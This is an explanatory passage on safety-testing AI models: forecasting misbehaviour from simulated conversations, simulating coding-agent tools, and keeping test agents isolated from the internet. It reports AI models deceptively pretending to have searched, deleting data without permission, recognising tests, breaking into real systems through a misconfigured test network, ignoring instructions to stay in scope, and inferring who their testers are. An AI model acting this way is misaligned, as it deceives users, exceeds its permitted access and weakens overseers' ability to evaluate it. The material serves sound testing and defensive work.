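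Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results, though they had already updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but they came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates did change.

The largest forecasting error involved *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

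Agreement between the forecast and the rate measured after release is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the same grading model for both. If that model always misses a certain kind of lie, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. The sample can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

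The method made the tests much harder to recognise as tests. On three measures of test recognition, the rates for simulated and real conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. Outsiders can use a similar method, though less accurately. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

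Agents are harder to test in simulation because their work depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues tried simulating this work using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the agent's tools with four resources: the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some live services. A judge model then classified work as simulated or real. It mistook simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had improved the simulator by testing it against this type of judge, so another judge might detect differences that this one missed.

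OpenAI used the same approach to compare Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning suggested awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models, so using real tasks had evidently not stopped models from suspecting a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious cases, but this would not exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

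Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour in these tasks was 0.063%, less than a four-hundredth of its attack rate in AISI's scenarios. The two results are compatible because OpenAI sampled ordinary requests, which may not have included any situations like the ones AISI invented, while AISI searched for one kind of failure in situations likely to cause it. A developer needs both kinds of test for the same reason that a carmaker needs both ordinary traffic and a guided search.

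### Keeping the test away from the real world

Testing a dangerous agent in simulation is safe only if nothing it does in the test reaches the real world. Driving software in a simulator controls only a simulated car, but a software agent can send the same command to a fake server or a real one. If someone leaves a connection to a real server open, the harmful act the test was meant to reveal can harm a real person.

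In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet, as Help Net Security reports. Agents in a routine AISI test also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In response, AISI built controls on when agents can use the internet and a monitoring system to detect and block malicious activity as it happens, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

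Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the later Zero Energy tests with the internet off. The router mistake in those tests gave the models access they shouldn't have had, but only to other machines in the simulation. Even an experienced team can misconfigure a network months after a serious incident, so testers should have more than one barrier between the agent and the outside world. An instruction to stay in scope doesn't count as a barrier, because Astra still attacked in 4 of 49 runs after AISI gave it that instruction.

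An agent is easiest to isolate when the replies it receives are invented, because it doesn't need a network connection. Making the replies more realistic can weaken that isolation. In OpenAI's coding tests, the model that simulated the tools could read from live services, though the agent under test could not use them directly. Read-only access prevents the simulator from changing or deleting anything, but a search request can still carry private information to an outside service. A saved copy of the service's data would be safer but less current.

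Information can also leak into the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent running on an isolated computer had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities, despite initial countermeasures. Such leaks are a security problem and make the test less valid, because an agent that learns it is working for a safety-testing organisation has good reason to suspect a test.

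Before running the refund agent, the developer should try to reach an outside website from inside the fake shop and confirm the attempt fails. The harness should stop the run if the agent tries to connect to anything outside. The fake shop should also use bank details that don't work anywhere else, so the agent can't spend real money even if the other two precautions fail.
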